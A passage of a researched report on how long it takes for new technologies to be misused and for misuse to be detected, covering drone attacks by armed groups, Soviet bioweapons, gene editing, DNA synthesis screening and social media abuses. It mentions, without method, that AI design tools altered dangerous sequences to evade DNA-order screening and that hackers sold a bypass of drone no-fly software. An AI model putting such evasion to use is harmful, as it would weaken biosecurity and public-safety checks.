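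Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen adopted attack drones only in mid-2023, more than ten years after the Phantom appeared. Its leader at the time, Khaled Batarfi, wanted to revive the image of a declining group, and the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, helped it get the drones. This case fits poorly with Braun's argument that a group must be well established before it takes up drones, because it has to survive both retaliation and the embarrassment of failed attacks. Batarfi seems to have turned to drones partly because his group was weak. Braun's argument about supply networks holds up better. His example was Boko Haram in Nigeria, which he thought lacked the connections to import drones. Its offshoot, the Islamic State's West African branch, later acquired them and has used attack drones 15 times since 2024.

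### Counting the attacks

The best-known count of drone attacks by armed non-state groups comes from the Norwegian researcher Håvard Haugstvedt. *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?* (Haugstvedt and Jacobsen, 2020) collected 440 attacks from news reports and databases. Haugstvedt's update raised the total to 1,122 between 2006 and 2023, only 15 of them before 2017. The chart reproduced in Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025) gives 252 attacks in 2017, 34 in 2018, 129 in 2019, 105 in 2020, 206 in 2021, 116 in 2022 and 265 in 2023. Almost all of the 2017 attacks came from the Islamic State's defence of Mosul and Raqqa. Attacks fell sharply after the group lost its territory, but rose again in 2019.

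The count of 252 attacks worldwide in 2017 must be a severe undercount, because the Islamic State was dropping dozens of small bombs a day in Mosul that year. The data also include military-grade drones. Groups with ties to Iran account for 53.9 per cent of the attacks, and the Houthis alone for 431, so part of the growth reflects Iranian supply rather than the consumer market. The attacks killed 494 people, but at least 200 of them died in two attacks that also involved missiles.

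*What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks over five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Much of that total may come from Myanmar, where drones were rare before the 2021 coup and hundreds of armed groups now oppose the junta. The count includes insurgents as well as drug gangs, so some readers will hesitate to call all of these attacks misuse.

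Drone attacks can become common abruptly, as they did in Colombia. ACLED recorded one there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry's figures for the same years are 0, 61 and 333.

In West Africa, al-Qaeda's affiliate JNIM tried its first drone attack in September 2023, dropping two bombs on a rival militia in Mali. Neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to ACLED data in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Its separatist allies say Ukrainians gave them a 30-day course in 2023 and they flew their first explosive drones at Malian and Russian forces about ten months later. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. The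 separatists' account fits both Dass's emphasis on teaching and the burst that Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage predicted.

### No-fly software, identification and counter-drone powers

DJI made the first change to a product. In April 2017, about six months after the first deaths, The Register reported that the company had used geofencing software to make large parts of Iraq and Syria no-fly zones for its drones. Within months, a group of Russian hackers was selling a way around the restriction for $200 per drone, and others then released a copy for free. DJI fixed the flaw, but owners who resented the company's control over drones they had paid for looked for another one. Islamic State pilots could use any flaw these owners found, even though the owners had no sympathy with the group.

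Armies had started working on countermeasures earlier, and by January 2017 the US Army was testing more than twenty systems for detecting and disabling small drones. Governments granted legal powers to counter drones at home in stages. In December 2016 Congress allowed the armed forces to bring down drones that threatened certain sensitive sites in the United States, and in October 2018 it gave similar powers to the Justice and Homeland Security departments. In December 2018 drone sightings closed London's Gatwick airport for 36 hours, and British police could not get approval to use a military counter-drone system. DJI tightened its no-fly zones around European airports in February 2019. The British Parliament gave police new powers to ground and inspect drones in 2021.

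Remote identification took longest. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a rule in January 2021 requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and position. Pilots had to comply from September 2023, nearly seven years after the first deaths, and the agency delayed enforcement until March 2024. The rule helps US police find careless or criminal pilots but does little against insurgents who build drones from parts or switch off the signal.

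Defences may have improved. Haugstvedt and Jacobsen recorded 21 per cent of attacks as intercepted, and the share in the larger dataset is 37.3 per cent. If the coding stayed consistent, defenders stopped nearly half of the newly added attacks. But many of those added attacks were Houthi drones flying into Saudi or American air defences, so the figure is weak evidence of how well soldiers can stop a quadcopter. In January 2025 DJI stopped automatically blocking flights near American airports and other sensitive sites, and replaced the blocks with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

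## Genetic engineering and DNA synthesis

Harmful uses of genetic engineering are harder to detect than a drone bombing, which leaves wreckage and witnesses, because biologists work indoors and a government can usually hide a laboratory. Genetic engineering also reached outsiders as a published method before anybody sold it as a product. *Construction of Biologically Functional Bacterial Plasmids In Vitro* (Cohen, Chang and colleagues, 1973) described joining pieces of DNA from separate sources and putting the result into bacteria, where it worked. Any competent laboratory could then repeat the experiment, so the release date of recombinant DNA is November 1973, when the paper was published. Gene editing and the sale of made-to-order DNA came later and have their own release dates and quite different records.

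### The Soviet weapons programme

The Soviet Union decided to use molecular genetics for weapons before the paper came out. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of a programme that had existed since 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives a wider range, 1969 to 1971. Until then, military scientists had relied on natural strains and traditional selection.

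The Soviet weapons programme's promoters could anticipate genetic engineering because they read Western journals. The main promoter was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. His colleague Aleksandr Baev recalled sensing that bigger things were coming when he read a 1969 paper in *Nature* on isolating bacterial genes. Soviet biology was badly behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theories. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs, but that one weapon would win full support. Zilinskas is unsure whether the remark is genuine, though several of the programme's scientists said Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in weapons.

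The decision came about two years before the 1973 paper. Laboratory work began after the paper but before the Asilomar meeting of February 1975, a lag of at most fifteen months.

Results came much more slowly. Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that ran much of the work, made altering the genes of known pathogens its top priority only in 1984, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Leitenberg reports that Soviet stockpiles in 1990 still held only unmodified strains. According to a 2019 University of Maryland presentation, engineered agents had been tested and were ready by then, but the Soviet state was falling apart. Even with dozens of institutes and ample money, the programme took about fifteen years to get from its first experiments to an agent it could have put in a weapon.

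### How it stayed hidden

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors. American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification and a ban on research from Britain's draft. The Asilomar meeting was no more likely to expose weapons work. About 150 people attended, 16 of them journalists (Cobb 2025, *Money and murder*). The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda for fear of alarming people, on the pretext that the treaty already dealt with it, according to South Seattle Emerald's summary of Cobb's article, *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Three Soviet delegates concealed their links to the weapons work and let their colleagues keep believing that Soviet biology was far behind.

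Inside the Soviet Union, each Biopreparat institute had layers of cover stories. Local people were told that it did civilian research, which was true of about 15 per cent of the work. Many of the staff were told that it was preparing defences against a biological attack. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the aim was offensive, and at one institute they numbered thirty out of 4,200 employees. The University of Maryland presentation also quotes a senior scientist, Igor Domaradskij, as saying that only an infant could have failed to guess. The cover stories probably fooled fewer insiders than one would expect from these figures, but the KGB had two departments in every institute, so insiders' guesses were of little use to anyone outside.

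The best clue to a Soviet biological weapons programme came from the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. According to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Soviet officials seized the doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons plant. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Moscow replied that the protests were damaging the Biological Weapons Convention. Some people in the West suspected a Soviet weapons programme within about five years of the first gene-splicing work, but they could not prove it and had no access to the laboratories.

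Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, settled the matter by defecting to Britain. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October 1989. Zilinskas writes March 1989, but this is probably a slip, since he and Leitenberg wrote the standard history of the programme together and the Maryland presentation also gives October. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed an effort ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. Detection took between fourteen and fifteen years from early 1975, and almost eighteen from the decision of 1971.

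Washington and London first protested jointly in March 1990, according to Leitenberg, or on 15 May, according to the Maryland presentation. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the programme. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted its existence in 1992, under American pressure, and conceded that it had continued until March of that year.

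Nobody is known to have been attacked with an engineered organism, so all this counts as preparation, not serious misuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the historians' warning that "much remains to be discovered", including whom the weapons were for. On what is known, recombinant DNA is a censored case with a lag of at least 53 years, and one government spent two decades of that time preparing for such misuse.

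### He Jiankui's edited babies

In June 2012 a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published the gene-editing method CRISPR, which made it far cheaper and easier to cut DNA at a chosen place. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, used it on embryos from couples in which the father had HIV, to try to make the children resistant to the virus. The first edited children, twin girls, were born in autumn 2018, more than six years after the method was published, and a third was born in 2019.

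*MIT Technology Review* broke the story on 25 November 2018, within weeks of the twins' birth. A few foreign scientists had known much longer. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, heard about the pregnancy from He in April and told him privately that he disapproved. The public found out this quickly only because He wanted fame and was preparing to announce the births himself. The Chinese authorities stopped his research within days. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and since March 2021 Chinese criminal law has explicitly prohibited implanting edited embryos.

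This is hard to call misuse under the working rule, because he was trying to benefit the girls and no death or serious injury is known. Any harm was a by-product, as with the companies that the first section left out. But he forged the ethical approval and exposed the girls to unknown risks for little medical reason, since their parents had safer ways to protect them from HIV. A reader who considers experimenting on children without good reason harmful in itself could count this as a minor misuse, with an onset lag of a little over six years.

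In November 2026 Fierce Biotech reported that the Chinese authorities had dismissed two researchers over the death of a child in a gene-editing study. The death meets the severity test, but a death counts as a harmful use here only if somebody intended harm, and on the facts reported this was a medical experiment that went wrong.

### Viruses from made-to-order DNA

Companies were selling custom-made genes by about 2000. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at Stony Brook, New York, announced that it had built infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta later did the same with horsepox, a larger virus related to smallpox. Their work became public in July 2017 and appeared in a journal in January 2018. Neither research project harmed anyone, but both showed that a person might obtain a dangerous virus without a natural sample.

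No attack with a synthesised organism is publicly known, so the lag is at least 24 years, counting from the poliovirus paper. There are three competing explanations for the lack of known attacks, and each has some evidence behind it.

Most specialists attribute the lack of attacks to the difficulty of making a pathogen. For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the AI policy institute GovAI, Righetti (2025) interviewed virologists and security experts and found them strongly divided. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a pathogen outside their speciality, while others thought that most novices could manage it with online resources and courses. Righetti agrees with a 2018 review by the US National Academies, which concluded that making a known virus is hard but within reach of someone with fairly common laboratory skills.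 If that is right, difficulty alone cannot explain a quarter of a century without an attack.

Perhaps hardly anyone has tried. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by violent non-state groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only 130 of the attempts were biological, and 26 of those succeeded in obtaining something. A stricter count by the researcher Seth Carus found only 14 cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons in the twentieth century, eight of whom acquired them. The counts differ mostly because they define an attempt differently. People who want to kill also have simpler means. The cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times with biological agents before it turned to sarin.

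Another possibility is that attempts have gone undetected. Failures rarely leave a public record, and Righetti warns that databases capture successes more easily. Officials in Reedley, California, found an illegal biological laboratory by chance, because of a breach of building regulations. A study of terrorists who acted alone in the United States found an average of about 1,900 days, more than five years, between the first preparatory act and arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. Even a successful attack may be mistaken for a natural outbreak. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among food handlers until the guru accused some of his own lieutenants a year later.

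These explanations are compatible, and the record does not show how much each contributes. The record is good evidence that no synthesised virus has caused an obvious mass killing, but weak evidence about attempts, since a person who ordered DNA, worked for two months in a garage and gave up would not appear in any database.

### Estimating what has never happened

Righetti has no attacks to count, so he breaks one kind of attack into stages and looks for comparable cases for each. In his scenario, one person or a group of up to five makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies the number of people with the training and money by the share who could make a virus, the share of those who would get past practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

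| Stage | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with training and money | 150,000 | 20 million | Good: education and wealth statistics |
| Could make a known virus | 20% | 1% | Weak: experts disagree |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | Moderate: past plots |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | Weak: experts disagree |
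| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Weak: no public estimate |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Good: natural pandemics |

A third group of about 200 million less qualified people adds a little more. In total, he estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could do it, and that the chance of one of them causing an epidemic is about 0.15 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent.

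Righetti's comparisons vary in quality. To estimate how long a would-be attacker persists, he uses the planning times of past bombers and poisoners and a survey of 46 specialists and 22 forecasters with strong records. He concludes that of those who put in a month's work, about a third would last three months and 8 per cent would last a year. He then checks this against how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. For laboratory skill he uses error rates from surgery. With a 3 per cent chance of a mistake at each of fourteen hard steps, the chance of getting through them all is 65 per cent. He admits that the relevance of such analogies is an obvious problem and uses them only as rough checks.

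Splitting the problem up lets a critic dispute one number without rejecting the rest, but it can also make the final estimate look better founded than its weakest input. The share who would try each year is close to a guess, and the final estimate is proportional to it. Righetti notes that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions. Six specialists and five forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median of 0.1 per cent a year, close to his own estimate, but they had his estimates to start from, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

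The historical record can hardly test the model. At 0.15 per cent a year, the chance of 24 years without such an epidemic is about 96 per cent. At 1.4 per cent, the top of his range, it is still about 71 per cent. Both figures are too low, because fewer people had the skills in 2002. The model is also consistent with failed attempts that went unseen. If the yearly rates in the table, and the lower one he gives the third group, apply to everyone and not just to capable people, two or three people a year make a serious attempt and nearly all of them fail.

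Righetti built the model to assess AI. If an AI system enabled an extra tenth of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with planning, the number of capable people would rise elevenfold, to about 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise by a smaller factor, to about 1 per cent, because he thinks graduates are less likely to try than specialists. The reviewers' median was 0.6 per cent. A chance of 1 per cent a year is a serious risk with millions of lives at stake, but there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of no epidemic in the following decade. Anyone who waited for an attack before judging the AI system dangerous would probably conclude that it was safe.

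### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order and the customer placing it. In 2006 *The Guardian* had a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address to show how little checking there was. Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders, and the US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. Like Britain's Explosives Act of 1875, these precautions came before any serious misuse, so there is no response lag to measure.

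Rules on screening DNA synthesis orders remain patchy. Righetti wrote in 2025 that no law enforced the government guidelines and that companies applied them very differently. In the United States, a 2024 framework was to make federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen, but an executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it just as it was taking effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. *AI and Biological Risk*, published after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, still reports that many suppliers are outside the consortium and have no strong legal duty to screen.

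Tests have found gaps in the screening system. Righetti cites a 2024 study in which Edison and colleagues showed that a buyer could disguise an order so that suppliers would fill it. The consortium's defenders disputed the study's methods but accepted that no screening solution existed for one type of order. In October 2025, researchers led by a Microsoft team reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter dangerous sequences enough for screening software to miss many of them. The software's makers had already issued an update that caught most, but not all, of the altered sequences.

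*AI and Biological Risk* argues that AI adds little to the danger while suppliers' screening of DNA orders is so uneven, and will matter more if screening improves. That is plausible, but screening also gives suppliers a record of who requested what, and those records are among the few places where a failed attempt at misuse might show up. Suppliers that do not screen are unlikely to notice one.

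## Social media platforms

Social media companies, unlike many DNA suppliers, record nearly everything their users do, so they might be expected to notice misuse quickly. Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004, YouTube followed in 2005 and Twitter in 2006. People have since misused these platforms in so many ways that a single onset lag for social media would mean little. In October 2006, for instance, a thirteen-year-old girl in Missouri killed herself after receiving cruel messages from a fake profile on MySpace, which was then about three years old.

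The five misuses below started or turned deadly roughly a decade after the platforms opened, but most also depended on something newer, such as cheap phones in Myanmar or an interface Facebook offered to outside developers in 2010. Outsiders warned the company, some of its staff became aware, and the public found out at different times, sometimes years apart and not always in that order.

### Incitement in Myanmar

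Facebook had been open for eight years before many people in Myanmar could use it. In 2012 only 1.1 per cent of the population was online, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). In 2013 the government opened the phone market to foreign companies. The price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and operators let customers use Facebook without data charges. By 2015 Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar.

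In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker studying online hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, met a Facebook vice president, Elliot Schrage, in California. He referred her to colleagues who, she says, could not deal with the problem. During 2014 the researcher Matt Schissler gave Facebook officials specific examples of online hatred, including a page whose Burmese title promised genocide against Muslims. The company removed that page. Schissler and David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, each gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters in the spring of 2015.

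In July 2014, a false story that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in the riots that followed in Mandalay, Myanmar. The American campaign group Media Matters reports that somebody had bribed the woman to make the accusation. If the riots count, Facebook's onset lag for incitement is ten years from its launch but only about one year from the opening of Myanmar's phone market. Riots in 2012 killed at least 80 people while anti-Rohingya posts were circulating on Facebook, but so few people were online that the posts can hardly have caused much of the violence.

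In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove some 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who led the UN's investigation, said social media had played a "determining role" (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). His team was more careful in its written report to the UN. The team described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate and the company's response as "slow and ineffective", but wanted an independent examination of how far the posts had led to real violence. The army had discriminated against the Rohingya for decades and had its own chain of command, so it is hard to know how much less violence there would have been without Facebook.

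The investigators presented their findings on 27 August 2018, four years and nine months after Callan's meeting. The same day, Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief, along with pages and accounts that almost 12 million people followed, CyberScoop reported. Facebook also admitted that day that it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018).

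In November Facebook published an assessment that it had paid a non-profit consultancy to write but did not edit. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, accepted the finding that Facebook had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using it to incite violence. In the company's defence, he wrote that the population had come online very quickly, ethnic tensions were old, and most people in Myanmar typed in a non-standard font that made it harder for software to find abuse. He also reported that Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages, and that it had found 63 per cent of the hate speech it acted on there before any user reported it, up from 13 per cent in late 2017.

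That improvement is real, but the percentage covers only posts Facebook acted on, so it could rise while most hate speech stayed up. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, said that the company's systems had caught inflammatory messages in September 2017, six local organisations replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us", and he apologised. In August 2018 Reuters and a law school team still found more than 1,000 posts attacking Muslims, some of them six years old.

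In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Myanmar's army had secretly run a Facebook campaign against the Rohingya for about five years, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic, highly secretive Facebook campaign*. Activists had complained of fake accounts in 2014, but the army's role in them took about five years to surface. It is unclear whether Facebook has since become better at finding such campaigns. According to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, many of the groups that used to monitor the platform closed or changed priorities after the 2021 coup.

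### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid staff to post online under invented identities. Its American operation began in 2014, according to the indictment the US Justice Department brought against it in February 2018. In June 2015 the journalist Adrian Chen described the agency in the *New York Times Magazine* and linked it to a hoax about an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant the previous September.

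Stamos (2017), then Facebook's chief security officer, disclosed on 6 September 2017 that about 470 fake accounts and pages, probably operated from Russia, had links to some 3,000 ads costing $100,000 between June 2015 and May 2017. He did not name the agency, but company representatives told members of Congress that a Russian "troll farm" had paid for the ads (Zipp 2017, *Monitor Daily Intro for September 7, 2017*). Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said this confirmed what many lawmakers had long suspected (Jalonick and Pearson 2017, *Facebook*).

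Detection therefore took about three years from the start of the operation, and more than two from Chen's article. Company staff had been working on the general problem for some of that time. Snopes (2017) gives 27 April 2017 as the date of a paper by Stamos and two colleagues on "information operations", meaning organised attempts to distort political opinion. But the ads were hard to recognise, because any one of them could have come from a real American. Few mentioned the election or a candidate. Most dealt with subjects such as race, immigration and gun rights, which Americans were already arguing about. A quarter of the ads targeted particular places, more often in 2015 than in the election year.

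Facebook's search also found about 2,200 ads, costing about $50,000, with much weaker signs of Russian origin, such as an American IP address on an account set to Russian. Some of these ads broke no rule. A Russian speaker in Chicago would show the same signs, so a wider search would have caught more innocent people along with more foreign propaganda.

The Russian operation, like Louis Beam's bulletin board, was propaganda and so counts only as a minor misuse, although it is far better known than most serious misuses in this history. If deceived voters count as victims, the operation was a serious misuse, and the onset lag for serious covert influence was ten years from Facebook's launch.

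### Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's 2010 developer interface let outside apps collect information about their users and those users' friends, who might never have heard of the app. In November 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, created such an app for his research. In early 2014 Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, approached him about using personality profiles to target voters.

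In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop apps collecting friends' data, but it let existing apps continue for a year. According to *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the extra year made Kogan an appealing partner because his app still had access that a new one would not get.

Kogan signed an agreement with the consultancy's British affiliate that June. Over the summer a survey firm paid between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and give the app access to their profiles. Half of the participants refused access at first, so the organisers promised not to take names or other identifying information, but took it anyway. They also collected data on 50 to 65 million of the participants' friends, including at least 30 million identifiable Americans. Kogan finished handing over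 the data in May 2015.

In its complaint against Facebook, the SEC (2019), the American stock market regulator, described what the company's employees knew. In September 2015 staff in the political advertising group asked for an investigation of Cambridge Analytica, which they called "sketchy (to say the least)". They suspected it of gathering user data automatically, a different abuse from getting the data through Kogan. On 11 December 2015 *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica was using data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Within days Kogan and Cambridge Analytica confirmed to Facebook that he had passed on personality scores, and Facebook told them to delete the data. In June 2016 Kogan admitted handing over the underlying data too. More than 30 Facebook employees, including senior managers, eventually knew that he had broken the rules.

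Facebook did not tell the public about the transfer of user data to Cambridge Analytica until 16 March 2018, the day before newspapers published a much fuller account. Until then, its reports to investors described such misuse as something that might happen. In March 2017 its spokespeople told several reporters that an investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing. At least two of these statements referred only to the consultancy's work on the Brexit and Trump campaigns and did not deny the data transfer, but the SEC still considered them misleading. Facebook paid $100 million in July 2019 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019).

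Shareholders made harsher allegations in a lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court as *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024). They put the number of affected users at about 87 million and alleged that by the summer of 2016 Facebook expected $75 million to $85 million in advertising revenue through Cambridge Analytica, which gave it a reason not to investigate closely. These are one side's claims, but Facebook's own records, as the SEC described them, show that staff kept seeing signs of misuse throughout 2016.

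The Cambridge Analytica case counts as serious under the hundred-person test if people whose personal data is taken by deceit are victims, which seems right. The misuse began about four years after Facebook released the interface in 2010. Facebook staff had confirmed the data transfer by the end of 2015, about a year and a half after the misuse began. Most of the story was public that month, but the scandal broke 27 months later, after Donald Trump's election had probably made readers care more about the firm that worked for him.

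### The Islamic State's online plotters

Islamic State's "virtual plotters", as Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues call them, used social media to direct attacks by people they had never met. They found sympathisers, helped them choose targets, sent bomb-making advice and encouraged them when they wavered. The method developed from the work of Anwar al-Awlaki, a Yemeni-American al-Qaeda preacher who posted his sermons on YouTube. By 2017, the Counter Extremism Project, a research organisation, had linked his videos and writings to about 90 known extremists. He influenced the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, eight years after YouTube opened. YouTube was only part of the cause, because the design of the bomb came from an online magazine.

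Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined the Islamic State, talked to individuals rather than addressing the public as Awlaki had. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues connect him to nine plots between May and August 2015. In one, two men opened fire at an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas, and a security officer killed them. Police stopped many of the other plots because Hussain often approached recruits on Twitter, where a single message could attract the authorities' attention.

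One of Hussain's recruits, in North Carolina, murdered a neighbour before the FBI arrested him for plotting a mass shooting. But the first plotted attack on the researchers' list to kill civilians was in Jakarta in January 2016, when attackers killed four people. Indonesian authorities believe that Bahrun Naim, who ran a blog and a channel on the messaging service Telegram, planned it. The onset lag is therefore almost ten years from Twitter's launch, but less than three from Telegram's in 2013. In July 2016 two attackers in Germany wounded about 20 people after discussing their plans in messages that only they and their handlers could read. One lost his nerve at the entrance to a music festival, and his handler told him to go to a restaurant instead. The German police had no advance warning of either attack.

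The Islamic State's propaganda on Twitter was easy to find because the group wanted people to see it. Between September and December 2014, the group's supporters ran more than 46,000 Twitter accounts, averaging about 1,000 followers each. Governments were already pressing social media companies to act. That November, a Twitter executive defended the company's tolerance by saying, "One man's terrorist is another man's freedom fighter".

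The companies began to resist seriously around the middle of 2015. Twitter suspended more than 1.2 million accounts for terrorist content between August 2015 and December 2017. That number doesn't show how well the suspensions worked, because a suspended user can open a new account. A 2016 study by J.M. Berger and Heather Perez provides better evidence, finding that accounts returning after suspension struggled to regain their followers. Suspensions did less to stop private conversations, where the handlers also gave their instructions.

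### Live video

Facebook opened live video to ordinary users in stages during the first months of 2016. On 13 June that year, Larossi Abballa, a French jihadist, murdered a police captain and his partner in Magnanville, near Paris, then threatened their three-year-old child on Facebook Live.

When Abballa broadcast live on Facebook after committing the murders, the platform was twelve years old, but live video had been generally available for less than six months. Anyone who relied on Facebook's earlier record to decide what to monitor would have watched for the wrong things. The broadcast could be considered a minor misuse because the murders had already happened, but it gave him an audience, which later killers also wanted.

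In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. The company said that fewer than 200 people watched it live and that the first user report came twelve minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook had announced in May 2017 that it would hire 3,000 more reviewers, partly because of violent videos, but it did not restrict access to the live feature for people who broke its most serious rules until May 2019. These steps came eleven months and almost three years, respectively, after the June 2016 attack in Magnanville, France, whose perpetrator had also streamed on Facebook Live.

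### Who knew, and when

| Misuse | Dated to | Outsiders warned | Staff knew | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement in Myanmar | July 2014 | November 2013 | November 2013 | Worldwide by March 2018 |
| Internet Research Agency | 2014 | June 2015 | By September 2017 | September 2017 |
| Cambridge Analytica | Summer 2014 | December 2015 | December 2015 | December 2015, widely in March 2018 |
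| Islamic State plotters | January 2016 (first plotted attack to kill civilians) | 2014 | 2014 | 2014 to 2015 |
| Live-streamed violence | June 2016 | None known | June 2016 | June 2016 |

Detection was slow in some cases because the harm was spread too thinly for any victim to notice. A voter who had seen a Russian ad, or whose friend had taken Kogan's survey, had nothing to report. Detection was also slow because the evidence needed to connect these small harms was in the companies' records. Researchers could count the Islamic State's supporters on Twitter because their accounts were public, but only Facebook could see that 470 American-looking accounts were linked. When the UN investigators asked how far hate speech had spread in Myanmar, Facebook could not give them figures for the country.

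Language barriers also hindered Facebook's moderation in Myanmar. In 2014 the company had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin, and in 2015 it had about four. Its form for reporting abuse was in English. When reviewers in Manila could not read a post, they told Facebook and left the decision to the company. Activists complained for six weeks about a post that called an aid worker a traitor before Facebook explained that they had reported the photograph rather than the text above it. As late as 2018, Facebook's translation tool translated a call to kill every "kalar", a slur for Muslims, as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech.

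These causes explain the Russian case well but explain much less about Myanmar and Cambridge Analytica, where outsiders or employees had identified the problem years before Facebook did much about it. The SEC alleged that when Facebook wrote its public reports, it had no procedure for considering what those 30 or more employees had learned about Cambridge Analytica. In Myanmar, the people who received the warnings apparently lacked either the authority or the Burmese speakers to act on them.

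The length of the detection lag therefore depends on who counts as able to act. If Schrage, a vice president, was able to act in November 2013, Facebook recognised the danger before the Mandalay riot, and nearly all the delay was in its response. If recognition required the company's leaders to accept that they had a serious problem, detection took about four years and the response came soon afterwards. The first reading seems fairer to the people who gave the warnings. On that reading, better detection tools alone would probably not have helped much.

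### Addiction and mental health

Many parents, schools and American states have sued social media companies over addiction, depression and self-harm among young users, and some of the cases reached juries in 2026. These claims mostly concern ordinary use. The plaintiffs argue that features such as endless scrolling harm children even when they work as designed. A jury can find that a company was negligent or failed to warn its users without finding that anyone meant to injure a child. Such claims, even if well founded, fall outside this report's definition of misuse, as does the loneliness of some people who use AI companions. A predator who uses a social media app to find a child does fall within the definition, because he intends the harm.

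## Open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and change. Outsiders have it from the day its author posts it, and the author, unlike Facebook, keeps no record of what they do with it. Security specialists' published figures for how quickly attackers exploit such code range from minus seven days to several years, mainly because the specialists measure from different events.

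For a security-testing tool, the lag runs from publication until a criminal or spy first does grave harm with it, which is an onset lag in the same sense as dynamite's eight years. For leaked attack code, it runs from the leak until someone other than its makers uses the code. For a hidden flaw, it starts when a programmer's mistake is released in widely used software and can end either when somebody finds the flaw or when somebody exploits it.

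### Tools published for defenders

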